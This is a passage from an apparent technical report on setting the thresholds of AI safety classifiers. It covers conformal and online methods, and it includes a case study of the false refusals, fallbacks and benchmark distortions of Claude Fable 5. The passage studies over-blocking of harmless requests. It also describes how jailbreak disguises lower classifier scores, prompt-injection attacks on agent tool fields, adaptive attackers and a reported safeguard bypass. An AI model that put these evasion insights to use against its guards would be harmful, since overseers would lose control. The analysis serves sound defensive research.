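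A fallback may be a lower-risk way to explore, because the conversation continues and may show what the user wanted. Testers can also try the guard on questions they already know are harmless. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* did this from outside the company, using academic multiple-choice questions. Such tests add no risk, but exam questions may not resemble the requests that the guard wrongly blocks in practice.

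Valdrighi and colleagues avoid exploration. Their method trains a model on the true outcomes of accepted cases. For rejected cases, it uses the worst outcome consistent with a known range of probabilities. In simulated lending, it performed almost as well as training with every outcome known. But the method depends on a narrow range, and a developer who can't rule out catastrophic harm from a class of blocked requests may not have one.

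## Conformal methods for setting thresholds

A developer who wants a guard to catch 99% of harmful requests has to choose the threshold using a limited number of labelled examples. A threshold that catches 99% of the harmful examples may catch only 98% of later harmful requests if the sample happened to contain few with low scores. Conformal methods correct for this and limit one kind of error, such as missed harmful requests, for any estimator, however noisy or badly calibrated, provided that new cases resemble the examples.

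### Exchangeability and the threshold rule

Cases are exchangeable if they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes what can come next. Requests are not exchangeable if attackers change their wording halfway through the month.

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. Researchers usually use it to produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, but it can also set a guard's threshold. In split conformal prediction, the most convenient version, the developer trains the estimator on one set of data, freezes it, and then uses it to score a separate set of n harmful examples.

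If a new harmful request is exchangeable with those examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. If the developer sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest example score, the guard misses four of the examples. It misses the new request only if that request's score takes one of the five lowest places in the combined ranking. With 499 examples, the chance of that is 5/500, or 1%.

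To keep the chance of a miss at or below a limit α, the developer takes the highest threshold at which

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 counts the new request as a miss. With 499 harmful examples and a limit of 1%, the guard can miss at most four of them. With 99 examples, it must catch all of them. With fewer than 99, even a threshold that misses none fails the test, so the guard can meet the limit only by flagging everything.

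### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the rule from yes-or-no errors to losses of different sizes. The loss must have a maximum, and more caution must never increase it. If the maximum is 1, the developer chooses the least cautious setting at which

(total loss on the examples + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

If missing a request for a weapon recipe counts as 1 and missing an insult counts as 0.1, a guard calibrated on 499 examples with a limit of 1% could miss four recipe requests or 40 insults among those examples.

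The proof begins with a hypothetical developer who also knows the new case's loss. This developer could choose the least cautious setting at which the n + 1 losses average at most α. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that setting is at most α. In reality its loss is unknown, so the rule uses the worst value, 1, in its place. The resulting setting is at least as cautious as the hypothetical one, and extra caution can't raise the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

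Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that, for losses of up to 1, the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1) if the examples are independent and the losses vary smoothly enough. With 499 examples and a limit α of 1%, the expected loss is between 0.6% and 1%.

The proof fails for quantities that can rise as the system becomes more cautious, such as the share of flags that are wrong. For these, the rule can exceed its limit by almost any amount. A simple fix is to replace the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this can make the system much more cautious.

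### Which error the guarantee limits

Conformal calibration guarantees a limit on one type of error but doesn't make the estimator more accurate, so its noise still adds errors of the other type. Calibrating on harmful examples limits misses while the noise adds false refusals, as shown earlier, and calibrating on harmless examples limits false refusals while the noise adds misses. For example, the noisy guard that flagged 11% of harmless requests in order to catch 99% of harmful ones would miss 11% of harmful requests if it could flag only 1% of harmless ones.

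*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) takes the first approach with a system that steers a robot's control model. It sets the threshold using only cases in which steering did harm, so the system steers in at most a share α of such cases. The guarantee does not limit how often the system fails to steer when steering would have helped.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) applied the second approach to email filters. They calibrated three classifiers on 2,000 legitimate emails, with a 1% limit on false positives, and compared the results with those from thresholds tuned in the ordinary way on a validation set.

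| Classifier | Distinct scores | Legitimate flagged, ordinary → conformal | Malicious or spam caught, ordinary → conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% → 0.6% | 99.6% → 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% → 0.8% | 93.8% → 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% → 0.1% | 88.7% → 56.4% |

All three met the limit, but GPT-4o missed nearly four times as many bad emails as before. It gave only ten different scores, so there were only ten useful places to set the threshold. One flagged 1.5% of legitimate emails, which was too many, and the next flagged 0.1%.

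A finer score helped much more than the choice of threshold. Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with some randomness and, under the conformal limit, caught 28.5% of bad emails using the score from a single run and 73.2% using the average score from three runs. The false-positive rate was about 0.5% in both cases. Breaking ties at random raised detection to 80%, but 17% of decisions then depended on a random draw.

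Guards that reason before they answer can have the same problem. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested one that scored 99.8% of cases at almost exactly zero or one. With false positives limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its detection rate. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to widen the gap between its confidence in correct and incorrect reasoning steps. They report that this made conformal risk control more efficient.

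### Average and high-confidence guarantees

The 1% limit is an average over many possible calibration sets as well as many new requests, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, but a developer has only one calibration set. If that set has 499 examples and the threshold misses four of them, there is a 44% chance that the threshold's true miss rate is above 1%.

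Angelopoulos and colleagues found a similar spread when they set a 10% limit on the share of tumour pixels that an image model missed. They used 1,000 calibration images and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data. The model missed 9.87% of tumour pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points across splits. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit, although part of the spread came from the limited number of test images.

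Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a stronger guarantee, in which the threshold's true error rate is at most α with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For each candidate threshold, the developer tests the hypothesis that its error rate is above α. For misses, a threshold passes if

P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ misses) ≤ δ

That is, a guard with a true miss rate of α would have at most a δ chance of doing this well. The developer starts with the most cautious threshold, moves towards more permissive ones and stops at the first failure. Stopping there limits the overall chance of approving a bad threshold to δ, however many thresholds the developer tests.

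Requiring 95% confidence reduces the number of examples the guard may miss from four to one, given 499 examples and a limit of 1%. It also raises the smallest usable sample from 99 examples to 299. The next table shows the share of harmless requests that the same noisy guard would then flag, averaged over possible calibration sets. With unlimited data, it would flag 11%.

| Harmful examples | Misses allowed, average guarantee | Harmless flagged | Misses allowed, 95% confidence | Harmless flagged |
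|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 17% | No threshold passes | 100% |
| 299 | 2 | 13% | 0 | 27% |
| 499 | 4 | 12% | 1 | 21% |
| 999 | 9 | 12% | 4 | 18% |
| 4,999 | 49 | 11% | 38 | 13% |

The estimator and the 1% limit are the same in every row. A developer with 299 examples who wants 95% confidence flags more than twice as many harmless requests as one with unlimited data, and could remove most of the difference by labelling more harmful examples. Some of the caution may also come from the rule used to set the threshold. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes a way to improve any rule that gives the average guarantee.

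Learn then Test also works for losses that can rise as caution increases, and for several limits at once. For example, a developer could require at most 1% misses and at most 5% false refusals. If no threshold passes, the developer needs a better estimator or more examples.

### Neyman-Pearson classification

Neyman-Pearson classification also limits one kind of error, then makes the other as rare as possible. The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that flagging the cases with the highest likelihood ratio L, which was used earlier to correct for prevalence, gives the fewest false positives for a given miss rate. Conformal methods instead use whatever score the developer supplies. In practice L is unknown, so developers train a score and set its threshold on examples of one class. If they use the binomial test to set it, they get the same threshold as Learn then Test.

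Neither approach accounts for how bad a missed harmful request is compared with a false refusal. In the noise example, with one harmful request in 10,000, a threshold that catches 99% of harmful requests is the best choice for the noise-free guard if a miss is about 4,200 times as bad as a false refusal. For the guard with σ = 1, it is the best choice only if a miss is about 72,000 times as bad. A developer who keeps the 99% requirement as the estimator gets noisier is therefore treating a miss as much worse relative to a false refusal, probably without having chosen to.

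### When no threshold meets the limit

Some developers limit the share of errors among the cases a system answers, and let it withhold the rest. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the least it must withhold. Let μ be the model's error rate if it answered everything. At best, every withheld answer is wrong, so withholding a share w leaves μ − w errors among 1 − w answers. Keeping the error rate at or below α then requires

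w ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

To keep errors to at most 10% of the answers it gives, a model with an error rate of 24% must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers, and a model with an error rate of 42% must withhold at least 35.6%. In practice, a model that relies on confidence scores also withholds some correct answers, which raises these figures.

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit (up to 20%). Three versions of the statistical test approved a threshold in 51, 72 and 80 of them. No approved threshold led to an error rate above its limit on the test data. The combinations without an approved threshold mostly involved models whose error rates were well above the limit, so a sharper statistical test would not have helped much.

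A limit on the share of errors among accepted items suits question answering better than it suits a guard. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a guard that accepts every request keeps the harmful share of accepted requests far below 1%. A guard instead needs a limit on the share of harmful requests it misses.

A developer may not have enough data to show that a system meets an error limit, even when the limit is achievable. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many accepted examples are needed for an 80% chance of approval, when approval requires 95% confidence that no more than 10% of accepted cases are errors. If the true error rate is 5%, one group of cases needs 179 accepted examples, and fifty groups with a joint guarantee need 450 each. If the true error rate is 9%, the fifty groups need 13,407 each.

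The share of cases a system can accept also depends heavily on the model. Priye and colleagues found that a moderation classifier could accept 97% of cases with at most 10% errors. A model making tool calls could accept 79% of its calls with at most 20% errors, but only 17% with at most 10%. At the stricter limit, a user would see an agent that rarely acts, although most of its calls were correct.

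### Separate thresholds for the fields of a tool call

A limit on the average can also hide failures in a small but dangerous category. In an email tool, for example, text from a web page may properly influence the message field, but it should not change the recipient field. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, point out that if fields such as recipients and payment accounts make up 12% of all fields, an overall limit of 1% allows violations in about 8% of them. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks on AI agents, a single threshold kept the overall violation rate at 2.9%, under its limit of 10%, but let through every attacked field of this kind.

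Rahman and colleagues instead set one threshold for each type of field, using the same rule:

(violations + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n counts only the examples of that type. If a field's score is above its threshold, the system restores a trusted value where there is one. Otherwise, it withholds the field or asks for help. With a 1% limit, violations in recipient and account fields stayed between 0% and 0.3% across six models.

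The measure of how much harmless work still got done was only 9% to 15%, even though the detector in this test had access to the attacker's text, which a real one would not. Single-threshold methods ranged from 0.4% to 43% on the same measure, but each either exceeded the limit on some model or lost nearly all useful work on one.

Credentials, such as passwords, were too rare to have their own threshold. Each calibration set had at most 22 of them, and a 1% limit requires at least 99. Rahman and colleagues pooled them with other high-risk fields, so credentials have no separate guarantee.

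### Random judges and wrong labels

Developers often use a language model to judge the calibration examples. The judge's ratings and the assistant's own replies are partly random, so repeating the calibration can give a different threshold and a different rate of false refusals. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Variability*, reduced this variation by dividing the examples into G batches and taking a randomly weighted average of the losses in each. The rule then treats each batch as one example:

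(sum of the batch averages + 1) / (G + 1) ≤ α

The method provably keeps the average guarantee. In a question-answering test, the randomly weighted version gave the most stable thresholds and came closest to the permitted risk, while standard conformal risk control was more cautious than necessary. But a 1% limit now needs at least 99 batches, so the method would make a small calibration set more restrictive.

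Batching doesn't correct labels that are consistently wrong, and a few of these can ruin a threshold. If ten of the 499 "harmful" examples were in fact harmless and had the ten lowest scores, the threshold would be the fifth-lowest of those scores, because the rule allows four misses. The guard would then refuse about 55% of all harmless requests, even if its estimator separated the two classes almost perfectly. The same proportion of errors in a harmless calibration set would make the guard miss about half of all harmful requests. Rechecking the labels of the lowest-scoring "harmful" examples is therefore likely to prevent more false refusals than refining the statistics.

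A calibration set can also be correctly labelled but too difficult. If developers fill it with disguised attacks that real users rarely send, the threshold will be lower than their traffic requires.

### Adjusting caution during use

An online method changes the level of caution after each action instead of fixing it in advance. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use the rule

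λ ← λ + η(loss − α)

where λ is the level of caution (not the Lagrange multiplier of earlier sections), η is the step size and the loss lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1% and η = 0.1, one harmful outcome raises λ by 0.099 and each harmless outcome lowers it by 0.001. The two balance when one action in a hundred does harm.

If λ starts at λ₀ and the system does no harm once λ reaches λ_safe, the average loss over the first T actions is at most

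α + [(λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1] / T

With a gap of 1 between λ_safe and λ₀ and a step size of 0.1, the extra term is 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 actions and 0.11 after 10,000. The bound holds for any requests, including those from an attacker, as long as there is a fallback action that never does harm and accurate feedback after every action.

If the feedback contains random error with a mean of zero and a spread of at most σ, the bound increases, with probability at least 1 − δ, by only

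σ √(2 ln(1/δ) / T)

For σ = 0.5 and 95% confidence, this adds 1.2 percentage points after 10,000 actions, and less as the number of actions grows. Feedback delayed by up to D steps adds D/T.

Biased feedback can make the system too cautious. For example, a judge might wrongly report harm after 2% of harmless answers but never after a refusal. If every request is harmless and the limit is 1%, λ rises until the assistant refuses half of all requests, which brings the average reported harm down to 1%. Feedback that leaves out real harm makes the system too permissive.

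Overman and Bayati note that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes, because it limits a long-run average and becomes stricter only after harm has happened. It can work well for gradual change. When Kotte calibrated on earlier data and tested on later data, fixed thresholds exceeded their limit in 15 of 25 cases, while a related online method exceeded it in one.

### Shifted data and users who adapt

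Every guarantee from a fixed calibration set depends on new cases resembling the old ones. If the distributions of old and new cases differ by ε in total variation distance, the limit weakens from α to α + ε. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event. If 5% of harmful requests use a new disguise that the guard never catches, a guard calibrated to miss at most 1% of harmful requests can miss nearly 6%.

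False positives can also exceed their limit when the test data differ from the calibration data. Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection to flag at most 1% of them, but it flagged 2.1% of the legitimate emails in another collection. The email guardrail raised no false alarms on Xiao's 192 calibration replies, which would support a limit of about 0.5% by the conformal rule, but it later flagged 36% of one model's legitimate replies.

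Conformal thresholds can be corrected for only some changes in the data. When Priye and colleagues raised the share of requests outside a classifier's scope to 30%, the precision of its accepted cases fell to 75%, below the 90% target. Reweighting the calibration data with the exact new proportions raised precision to 93.5%, but the system then accepted only 45.5% of cases. With estimated proportions, precision reached only 86.7%. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) also adapts conformal risk control to changing data.

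Reweighting cannot help if the inputs look the same but more of the answers are wrong. Priye and colleagues simulated this by turning some confident correct answers into errors. At 5% severity, recalibrating on new labels restored precision to 91.3% but roughly halved the share of cases the system accepted. At 10% severity, no trial produced an approved threshold, so the system accepted nothing. Monitoring was also slow. It detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

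Kotte's tests of larger changes had similar results. In 16 transfers to a different dataset, the model's error rate on the new data was at least 40%, above the 10% limit. Fixed thresholds exceeded the limit in 14 transfers, and so did online updating at each of seven step sizes. A monitor that also received feedback on withheld answers never exceeded it, because it withheld answers whenever it could not confirm that they met the limit. Kotte proves that if a system gets feedback only on the answers it gives, no method that ever answers can guarantee such a limit under arbitrary change. Developers can get some of the missing feedback by auditing blocked requests.

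Users who react to the guard cause these changes deliberately or by accident. The table compares how this affects each guarantee.

| Method | What it limits | Main assumption | Effect of adapting users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, harmful examples | Average miss rate | New harmful requests are exchangeable with the examples | Attackers who find new disguises can break the limit |
| Conformal, harmless examples | Average false-positive rate | New harmless requests are exchangeable with the examples | New disguises raise misses but leave the limit intact, while new harmless uses can break it |
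| Learn then Test | Error rate, with a chosen confidence | Independent examples from the same source as new cases | Either kind of change can break the limit, depending on the examples |
| Online control | Long-run average harm | Accurate feedback and a harmless fallback | The limit holds, but harm may come in bursts |

Harmless users also adapt. If the guard refuses a question about killing a process, one user may reword it and others may stop asking such questions. The traffic then differs from the calibration set, even though nobody has tried to deceive the guard.

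A threshold can still work against attackers in practice. Rahman and colleagues simulated an attacker who tried several prompts and, of those that succeeded, sent the one that was hardest to detect. Their separate thresholds stayed within the limits, but they describe this as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

Even when the limit on misses holds, it applies to each request, not to each attacker. If a guard misses 1% of harmful requests, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To reduce that chance to 1%, the developer would have to limit misses to about 0.01% per request, which requires at least 9,900 harmful examples and a much lower threshold for everyone else.

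## False refusals in deployed assistants

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that blocked many harmless requests on purpose, then spent months trying to block fewer. Its announcements give figures for how often the safeguards triggered, but these are hard to compare because some count sessions, others count requests, and some include correct fallbacks.

### Sessions, requests and false positives

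At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. When they triggered in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5.

The share of requests affected could be much smaller than the share of sessions. If exactly 5% of sessions were affected and every session contained 20 requests, one fallback per affected session would mean that 0.25% of requests fell back. If every request in those sessions fell back, as might happen to a student revising for a biology exam, the share would be 5%.

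The 5% includes fallbacks on real attacks, so it is not an error rate either. Attacks are probably rare enough, though, that most fallbacks were on harmless requests.

Anthropic also uses "false positive" to mean something narrower than any harmless case that is flagged. In its August announcement about biology, it uses the term for blocks on content outside the categories it means to restrict. Those categories include virology, toxicology and molecular design, which it calls dual-use because the same work can help or harm. The table shows how this narrower sense applies to biology requests since August.

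| Blocked request | Is the sender harmless? | Does Anthropic count a false positive? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with interpreting lab results | Almost always | Yes |
| A very low-risk request inside the safety margin | Almost always | Yes, although the block is deliberate |
| A virology question from a vaccine researcher | Yes | No, because the topic is dual-use |
| Help with a biological weapon | No | No |

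A false-positive rate based on the sender's intent would include the vaccine researcher, so it would be higher than Anthropic's. A figure from OpenAI or Google would be comparable to Anthropic's only if it used the same unit, the same definition of a false positive, and the same rule for counting a switch to another model.

### A broad filter at launch

According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic described the launch settings as "deliberately more conservative" and expected fallbacks on benign requests to decline over time. The strictest filter, for biology, blocked almost all queries.

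Anthropic's reason was that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious actor, and that beneficial and harmful biology are hard to tell apart. Its example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

According to Anthropic, the alternative was to delay the model's release for weeks or months while the company improved the safeguards. Anthropic therefore chose the broad filter deliberately, but partly because its classifier was not yet precise enough for a narrower one.

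The fallback made this policy less harmful to users. Suppose missing a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one outright. By the earlier formula, the system should block a request once its probability of harm exceeds 1%. If using the fallback on a harmless request does a fifth as much damage as refusing it, the threshold drops to about 0.2%. A developer who offers a fallback can therefore reasonably flag more harmless requests than one who refuses outright.

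*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports, however, that developers who used the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API) got this fallback only if they had enabled a retry on Opus 4.8. Otherwise, the same flag produced an outright refusal, so a classifier error had worse consequences for them than for users of the apps.

Anthropic also began keeping data from business customers' use of its most capable models for 30 days. One stated purpose was to identify and reduce false positives, which requires a record of what the classifiers blocked.

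### How the safety margin works

In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests by how dangerous they look. Some are clearly harmful, such as a request to build a chain of software exploits. Others are ambiguous, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which both defenders and attackers need to do. The classifiers block both kinds. As a safety margin, they also block probably benign requests that look slightly less dangerous than the ambiguous ones, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

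The margin compensates for ordinary classifier mistakes and also reduces the usefulness of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour. If the classifiers block a wide band of harmless requests, a jailbreak that gets slightly past them may reach only that band and give the attacker nothing dangerous.

Suppose a classifier normally scores a request for an exploit at 0.9, and a disguise lowers the score by 0.3. The disguised request scores 0.6, so the classifier allows it with a threshold of 0.7 but blocks it with a threshold of 0.5. With the lower threshold, the same disguise would let through a request that normally scores 0.6, but that request is much less likely to be harmful.

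This protection increases false refusals. The noise-free guard in the earlier Gaussian example caught 99% of harmful requests and flagged 0.4% of harmless ones. If attackers can lower their scores by one standard deviation, the developer has to lower the threshold by the same amount to keep catching 99% of their requests. The guard then flags 4.7% of harmless requests.

To do without this part of the margin, the developer would need a classifier whose scores change less when an attacker disguises a request. More accurate scores on ordinary requests would not be enough.

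### The July classifier

The US government learned of the bypass that Amazon researchers had found and applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after the launch. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until July 1.

Anthropic reported that the bypass had allowed only the kind of routine defensive work that the safeguards block as a precaution. The new classifier closed the bypass but caused more false positives in everyday coding. The announcement doesn't include the size of the increase.

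AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that Fable 5 scored about 10 points lower overall on Apex Sway, an outside benchmark, than it had in June. The score fell most on observability tasks, which involve monitoring running software, while integration tasks seemed more stable. The stricter filter is a plausible cause, but the evidence is weak because a lower score does not show how many tasks the filter blocked or whether something else had changed.

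For Anthropic, one reported bypass was followed by a suspension of nearly three weeks, even though less capable models could do the same work. The additional false positives brought no comparable penalty. A company in that position has a strong reason to set its threshold lower than the harm to users alone would justify.

### The August biology update

In August, Anthropic replaced the broad biology filter with a narrower one. In its testing, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now answer many more everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and give healthcare professionals more support with clinical tasks. Dual-use requests still fell back to another model, which by then was the newer Claude Opus 5.

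The drop in total fallbacks depends on what share of them concerned biology. If that share was 40%, an 85% cut in biology fallbacks would lower the total by 34%.

The 85% figure suggests how broad the first filter was. If the new classifier still caught nearly everything Anthropic wanted to restrict, then about 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were on requests that Anthropic was now willing to allow. Those fallbacks were not necessarily estimation errors, because the rule at launch was to block almost all biology, and a classifier that blocked a question about lab results was applying that rule correctly.

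Anthropic added detailed exceptions for benign uses to the classifier's constitution, then retrained the classifier on new data based on those rules. Anthropic describes the result as better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, but the new exceptions would have reduced fallbacks even if the classifier had become no better at this.

Detection rates would help show how much the classifier improved, since moving the boundary alone would normally increase misses. Anthropic reports checking that the new version would "generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research. That is some evidence of improvement, but a classifier that "generally" triggers could still miss more than the previous version did.

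In its September announcement of Fable 5.1, Anthropic applies the 85% figure for the same update to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, whereas in August it applied the figure to biology-related fallbacks in general. The September wording doesn't include professional research, for which Anthropic continued to use its Opus models.

### Fable 5.1 and the 60% figure

The announcement of Fable 5.1 gives its main cybersecurity figure in two ways. It first reports that the new safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, and later that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These measures differ because some interventions are correct. Both would fall by about 60% only if correct interventions also fell by that much, or if there were hardly any to begin with.

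Part of the reduction came from a policy change that let Anthropic's Fable 5.1 find software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. If, for example, requests to find vulnerabilities had caused 40 of every 100 interventions, permitting them would remove those 40. The safeguards would then have to avoid only 20 of the other 60, or a third, to reach a 60% reduction.

The change also makes the term "false positive" misleading here. At the end of June, Anthropic had listed finding vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests it meant to block. The system card for Fable 5.1, a document on the model's safety tests, defines false positives as uses that the classifier is "not intended to block". By that definition, the earlier blocks on finding vulnerabilities were not false positives, so lifting them could not reduce the number of false positives.

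The 60% reduction compares Fable 5.1 with the previous safeguards on Fable 5, which probably included the stricter July classifier, so the reduction since launch may be smaller. For example, if that classifier had raised interventions from 100 to 150, a 60% reduction would leave 60, only 40% below the launch level.

In the system card, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable at cybersecurity, but it reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic also permitted more work, so having fewer false positives despite the wider margin is weaker evidence of a more accurate classifier than it would be if the rules had stayed the same. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on the less restricted Opus 5.

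### Fable 5.2 and the November pause

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards made it possible to offer the model to all users. Organisations that need the restricted abilities can apply for Mythos 5.2, which uses the same underlying model, through two verification programmes that Anthropic had recently expanded.

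Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive described a different response to imperfect classifiers. Amodei (2026) set out several voluntary steps to slow development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

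In June, Anthropic released a model with an imprecise classifier and accepted many false positives. In November, it chose to delay new models instead. It is unclear from the quoted passage whether the classifiers missed too much or blocked too much, although a standard that rises with a model's abilities suggests that Anthropic was worried about misses.

A higher standard can make the June solution impractical. The noisy guard in the earlier example flagged 11% of harmless requests when it caught 99% of harmful ones. To catch 99.9% of harmful requests, it would have to flag about 33% of harmless ones. A developer may prefer to wait for a better classifier rather than release a model that refuses so many harmless requests. This may explain the pause, though Amodei doesn't give this explanation in the passage.

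### Safeguards that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with safeguards against helping to develop advanced language models, because Anthropic feared this could speed up AI progress too much. According to the system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but the safeguards would make it less effective, for example by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. Users would not be told. Early press coverage described the safeguards differently, as a silent switch to a less capable model.

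Anthropic estimated that these interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But if those organisations sent a typical amount of traffic and all the affected requests were theirs, at least 30% of their requests would be affected. The share would be smaller if they sent much more traffic than average.

Anthropic soon reversed the decision to hide these safeguards. It apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

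Other complaints were about the safeguards that users could see. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* said the cybersecurity and biology filters seemed "quite sensitive", based on examples spreading online, though it considered Anthropic's use of them consistent with the company's views. Axios reported that such interventions were a major criticism among developers, citing Joseph Perla, the routing-company founder.

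These accounts are evidence that the blocks mattered to users, but they don't show how often blocks happened. People are more likely to post about a frustrating fallback than an ordinary answer, and a screenshot seldom shows how many requests came before it.

### What independent testers measured

Fallbacks also made it hard for outsiders to measure Fable 5's performance. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that flagged prompts never reached the model. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered them instead, and the software recorded the switch in a log entry separate from the answer. Testers who did not search the logs could therefore credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

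Suppose a benchmark has 100 equally difficult tasks, of which Fable 5 can solve 80% and Opus 4.8 can solve 60%. If the safeguards flag ten tasks, the expected results are as follows.

| Test condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 without safeguards | 80 |
| Flagged tasks go to Opus 4.8 | 78 |
| Flagged tasks get a refusal | 72 |

The first result measures the model's ability, while the other two measure what different customers would receive. All three are legitimate, but a tester has to say which one a score represents. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the Artificial Analysis ranking used fallback and put Fable 5 first, four points ahead of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered the flagged items for both systems, so Fable 5's lead must have come from the unflagged items.

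Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 had the same problem. On OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where the safeguards intervened. On most other benchmarks, an Opus model completed the task when the safeguards intervened. Anthropic notes that the safeguards probably lowered the results.

On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Both use the same underlying model, so the difference of about five points gives a rough idea of the safeguards' effect, though it also reflects chance variation between runs. It does not measure false positives, because some tasks may involve security work that Anthropic restricts on purpose. It also does not measure the share of tasks that the safeguards flagged, since Opus could still solve some of those.

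### XSTest and OR-Bench

Researchers often test for false refusals with fixed sets of prompts instead of real traffic. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts of ten types, including one asking how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts. The unsafe prompts show whether an assistant avoids false refusals only by answering everything.

OR-Bench, released in 2024, contains about 80,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful. A language model produced them by rewriting harmful requests. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that several leading models had refused.

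An assistant will usually have a much higher refusal rate on either benchmark than in ordinary use, because both focus on prompts that are likely to cause mistakes. Suppose an assistant refuses 10% of XSTest's safe prompts. If one request in 500 from the public resembles them, and the assistant refuses 0.01% of its other harmless requests, its overall false-refusal rate is about 0.03%.

A low benchmark rate can also be misleading. XSTest's safe prompts mostly test whether a model reacts too strongly to alarming words. An assistant could answer all of them and still have a filter that blocks calm, ordinary questions about biology, as Fable 5's did at launch. If a second model answered every blocked prompt as a fallback, a tester who counts only refusals would record none.

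XSTest is too small for a perfect score to rule out a low rate of false refusals. If its 250 safe prompts were a random sample of similar prompts, a model that answered all of them could still have a true refusal rate as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Each type has only 25 prompts, so a model that answers all the prompts of one type could still refuse as many as 11% of similar prompts of that type.

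OR-Bench's hard subset has more prompts, but they were selected because models had refused them, so the models used in the selection have high refusal rates on it by design. A newer model may refuse fewer of these prompts because it is better calibrated, or only because it makes different mistakes. Developers can also train on public benchmarks or similar prompts, which may lower refusal rates on those benchmarks more than in real use.

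Mistakes in the labels matter more as models improve. If 5% of the prompts in a supposedly harmless set were harmful, a model with perfect judgement would refuse 5% of the set, and the benchmark would count each refusal as an error. A model that refused only 2% would look better but would be answering harmful requests. Testers therefore need to read the refused prompts before comparing models whose refusal rates differ by a few percentage points.

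## Telling estimation error from deliberate strictness

At least four things could explain why a system refuses a harmless request. Its estimate of harm may be wrong, its developer may have deliberately set a low threshold, a rule may forbid the whole topic, or the text may not reveal the sender's intent. These explanations predict different results if the estimator improves while the developer keeps the same rules and still considers a miss k times as bad as a false refusal.

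| Cause | Example | With a better estimator and the same policy | What would remove the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A question about killing a Python process | The refusal disappears | A better estimator |
| Low threshold | A request with a true 2% risk, refused at 1% | The refusal remains | A higher threshold |
| Forbidden topic | A vaccine researcher's virology question | The refusal remains, and similar ones may increase if the system recognises the topic more reliably | A different rule |
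| Unreadable intent | A request to find flaws in code | The refusal remains | Information about the sender |

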